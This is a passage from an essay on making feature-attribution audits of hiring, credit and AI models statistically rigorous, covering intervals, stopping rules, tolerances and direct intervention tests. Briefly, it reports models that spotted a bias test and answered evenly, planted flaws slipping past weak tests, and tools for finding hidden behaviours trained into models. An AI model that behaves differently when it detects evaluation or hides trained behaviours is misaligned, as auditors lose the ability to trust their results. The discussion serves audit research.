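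*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that explanations depend on human choices such as the composition of the dataset, so a party that chooses the background sample can bias the result. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) notes that whoever picks the model also picks the explanation when several models are about equally accurate but rely on different features. The plan should therefore identify the exact model that makes the decisions.

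The stopping rule can be a fixed number of draws or an anytime-valid test like those of Zhou and colleagues. Auditors also need a rule for abandoned runs, because otherwise they could stop a run that was going badly and start again. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, every audit started uses part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it.

The plan should also state the tolerance and justify it. One way to do this is to count the applicants who score near the cut-off for an interview. If 3% of applicants score within 0.01 of the cut-off, an effect of up to 0.01 can change the outcome for at most 3%. The company and the regulator can then argue about whether that is acceptable before either knows the result.

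Auditors can still change their plans. Vohra and Ravikiran added the 12,000 hiring slots after seeing their first estimate, but they disclosed this and kept the new result separate from the planned tests. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of language-model benchmarks, goes further and lists every analysis by what the researchers had fixed before seeing the results. A short table like this in an audit report would help readers see which findings deserve the most weight.

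### "Repeated runs cost too much"

One run of Hwang and colleagues' largest credit experiment took about 24 hours, so a company with many models might reasonably refuse to do five runs every quarter.

But few claims require repeating everything. The 24-hour run needed about 920 million filled-in inputs because it scored every feature for thousands of people. The worked audit concerns one feature and needs two model calls per draw, or 20,000 in total, which would take about two seconds at the same speed. Using 1,537 draws for one person would take 3,074 calls.

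The objection is stronger for large language models, where one call can take seconds and cost real money. Variance reduction helps, and so does scoring a smaller random sample of inputs. If the budget is still too small, the auditor should report the wide interval and leave the claim undetermined. High computing costs justify making fewer claims, but not treating a single run as more precise than it is.

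### "Error bars lend authority to a poor method"

A narrow interval shows that the explainer has computed its target precisely, but not that the target answers the auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest reasons to worry about this. It covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and treat features separately when a model just adds up their effects. For reasonably flexible models, it proves that such scores alone cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

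If a model uses only one rating and an applicant's output equals the background average of 0.5, the rating's Shapley value is exactly zero. The output could still fall to 0.2 if the rating dropped by one point. The Shapley value would not reveal this, because it compares the applicant with the background population and contains no information about nearby ratings.

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME did much better.

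The theorem limits which questions an auditor should use attribution scores to answer. It does not undermine the worked audit, which compares women with men and makes no claim about small changes. An applicant who wants to know how much more income would have been enough needs a different method.

Attribution scores can also be tested by whether they predict outcomes. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored how much three self-driving systems relied on each region of their camera images when planning a route. It used three summary statistics of those scores, such as how concentrated they were, to predict which planned routes would hit something in recorded traffic. Given one route with a collision and one without, the predictions identified the one with the collision about 77% of the time, including in scenes not used to fit them. Predictions based on the counts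 and positions of nearby objects were right only 55% to 64% of the time. This is useful evidence for predicting collisions with attribution scores, though the collisions were simulated from recorded drives and the result does not carry over to credit or hiring.

Leaving out the interval would not reduce the false authority either, because a score of 0.004 looks exact without one. Still, in Yoo's experiment an AI auditor cited evidence from the wrong passage almost as often as relevant evidence, which suggests that technical detail can impress readers without informing them. An audit should therefore state the method's limits in the finding itself, next to the interval, not in an appendix.

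### "Safety claims should rest on direct tests"

For many claims, this objection is right. In the worked audit, the auditor could change only "woman" to "man" in each application and compare the two outputs. This takes 2,000 model calls for 1,000 women and involves no explainer noise. If the effects have the same spread of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0016, compared with 0.00255 for the attribution audit, which uses ten times as many model calls. The direct test also comes closer to what most people mean by relying on sex, because it uses each woman's real application instead of mixtures of two people's applications.

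*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a test of this kind. The test neutralizes features that stand in for a protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes, using two model calls per decision. It can miss stand-ins that the auditor did not think to list.

Attribution is most useful when the auditor doesn't know where to look, because it can search many features or components for the few worth testing. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a direct search needs about 20,000 model calls to have a 90% chance of noticing that a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, assuming the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features. A lender that has to name the main reasons for a refusal also needs a way to divide the outcome among features that interact, which changing one feature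 at a time does not provide.

Tools that look inside language models have so far done less well than their supporters hoped. *AuditBench* (2026) gives AI agents various tools to find hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into models. Tools that use the model's internal activity helped with some models, but the best tools that only question the model did better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that current internal tools give auditing agents no clear gains. These tests cover more than attribution scores, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether findings from implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

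Behavioural tests also have weaknesses. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications that differed only in a name or a hobby, the models ranked them all equal and, when asked, usually recognized the exercise as a test of fairness or bias. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, a gain at least as large as any demographic effect in the study. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving an automated auditor a codebase sometimes made it draw out less of the unwanted behaviour. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, weak test strategies often passed a model with a planted flaw.

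To support a claim that a component drives an unsafe behaviour, the auditor should therefore use attribution to choose candidate components, then intervene on them directly with prompts that were not used to choose them. The intervention result needs an interval over prompts and templates, a tolerance and a plan, just as the attribution score did. If the two results disagree, the auditor should base the claim about behaviour on the intervention.
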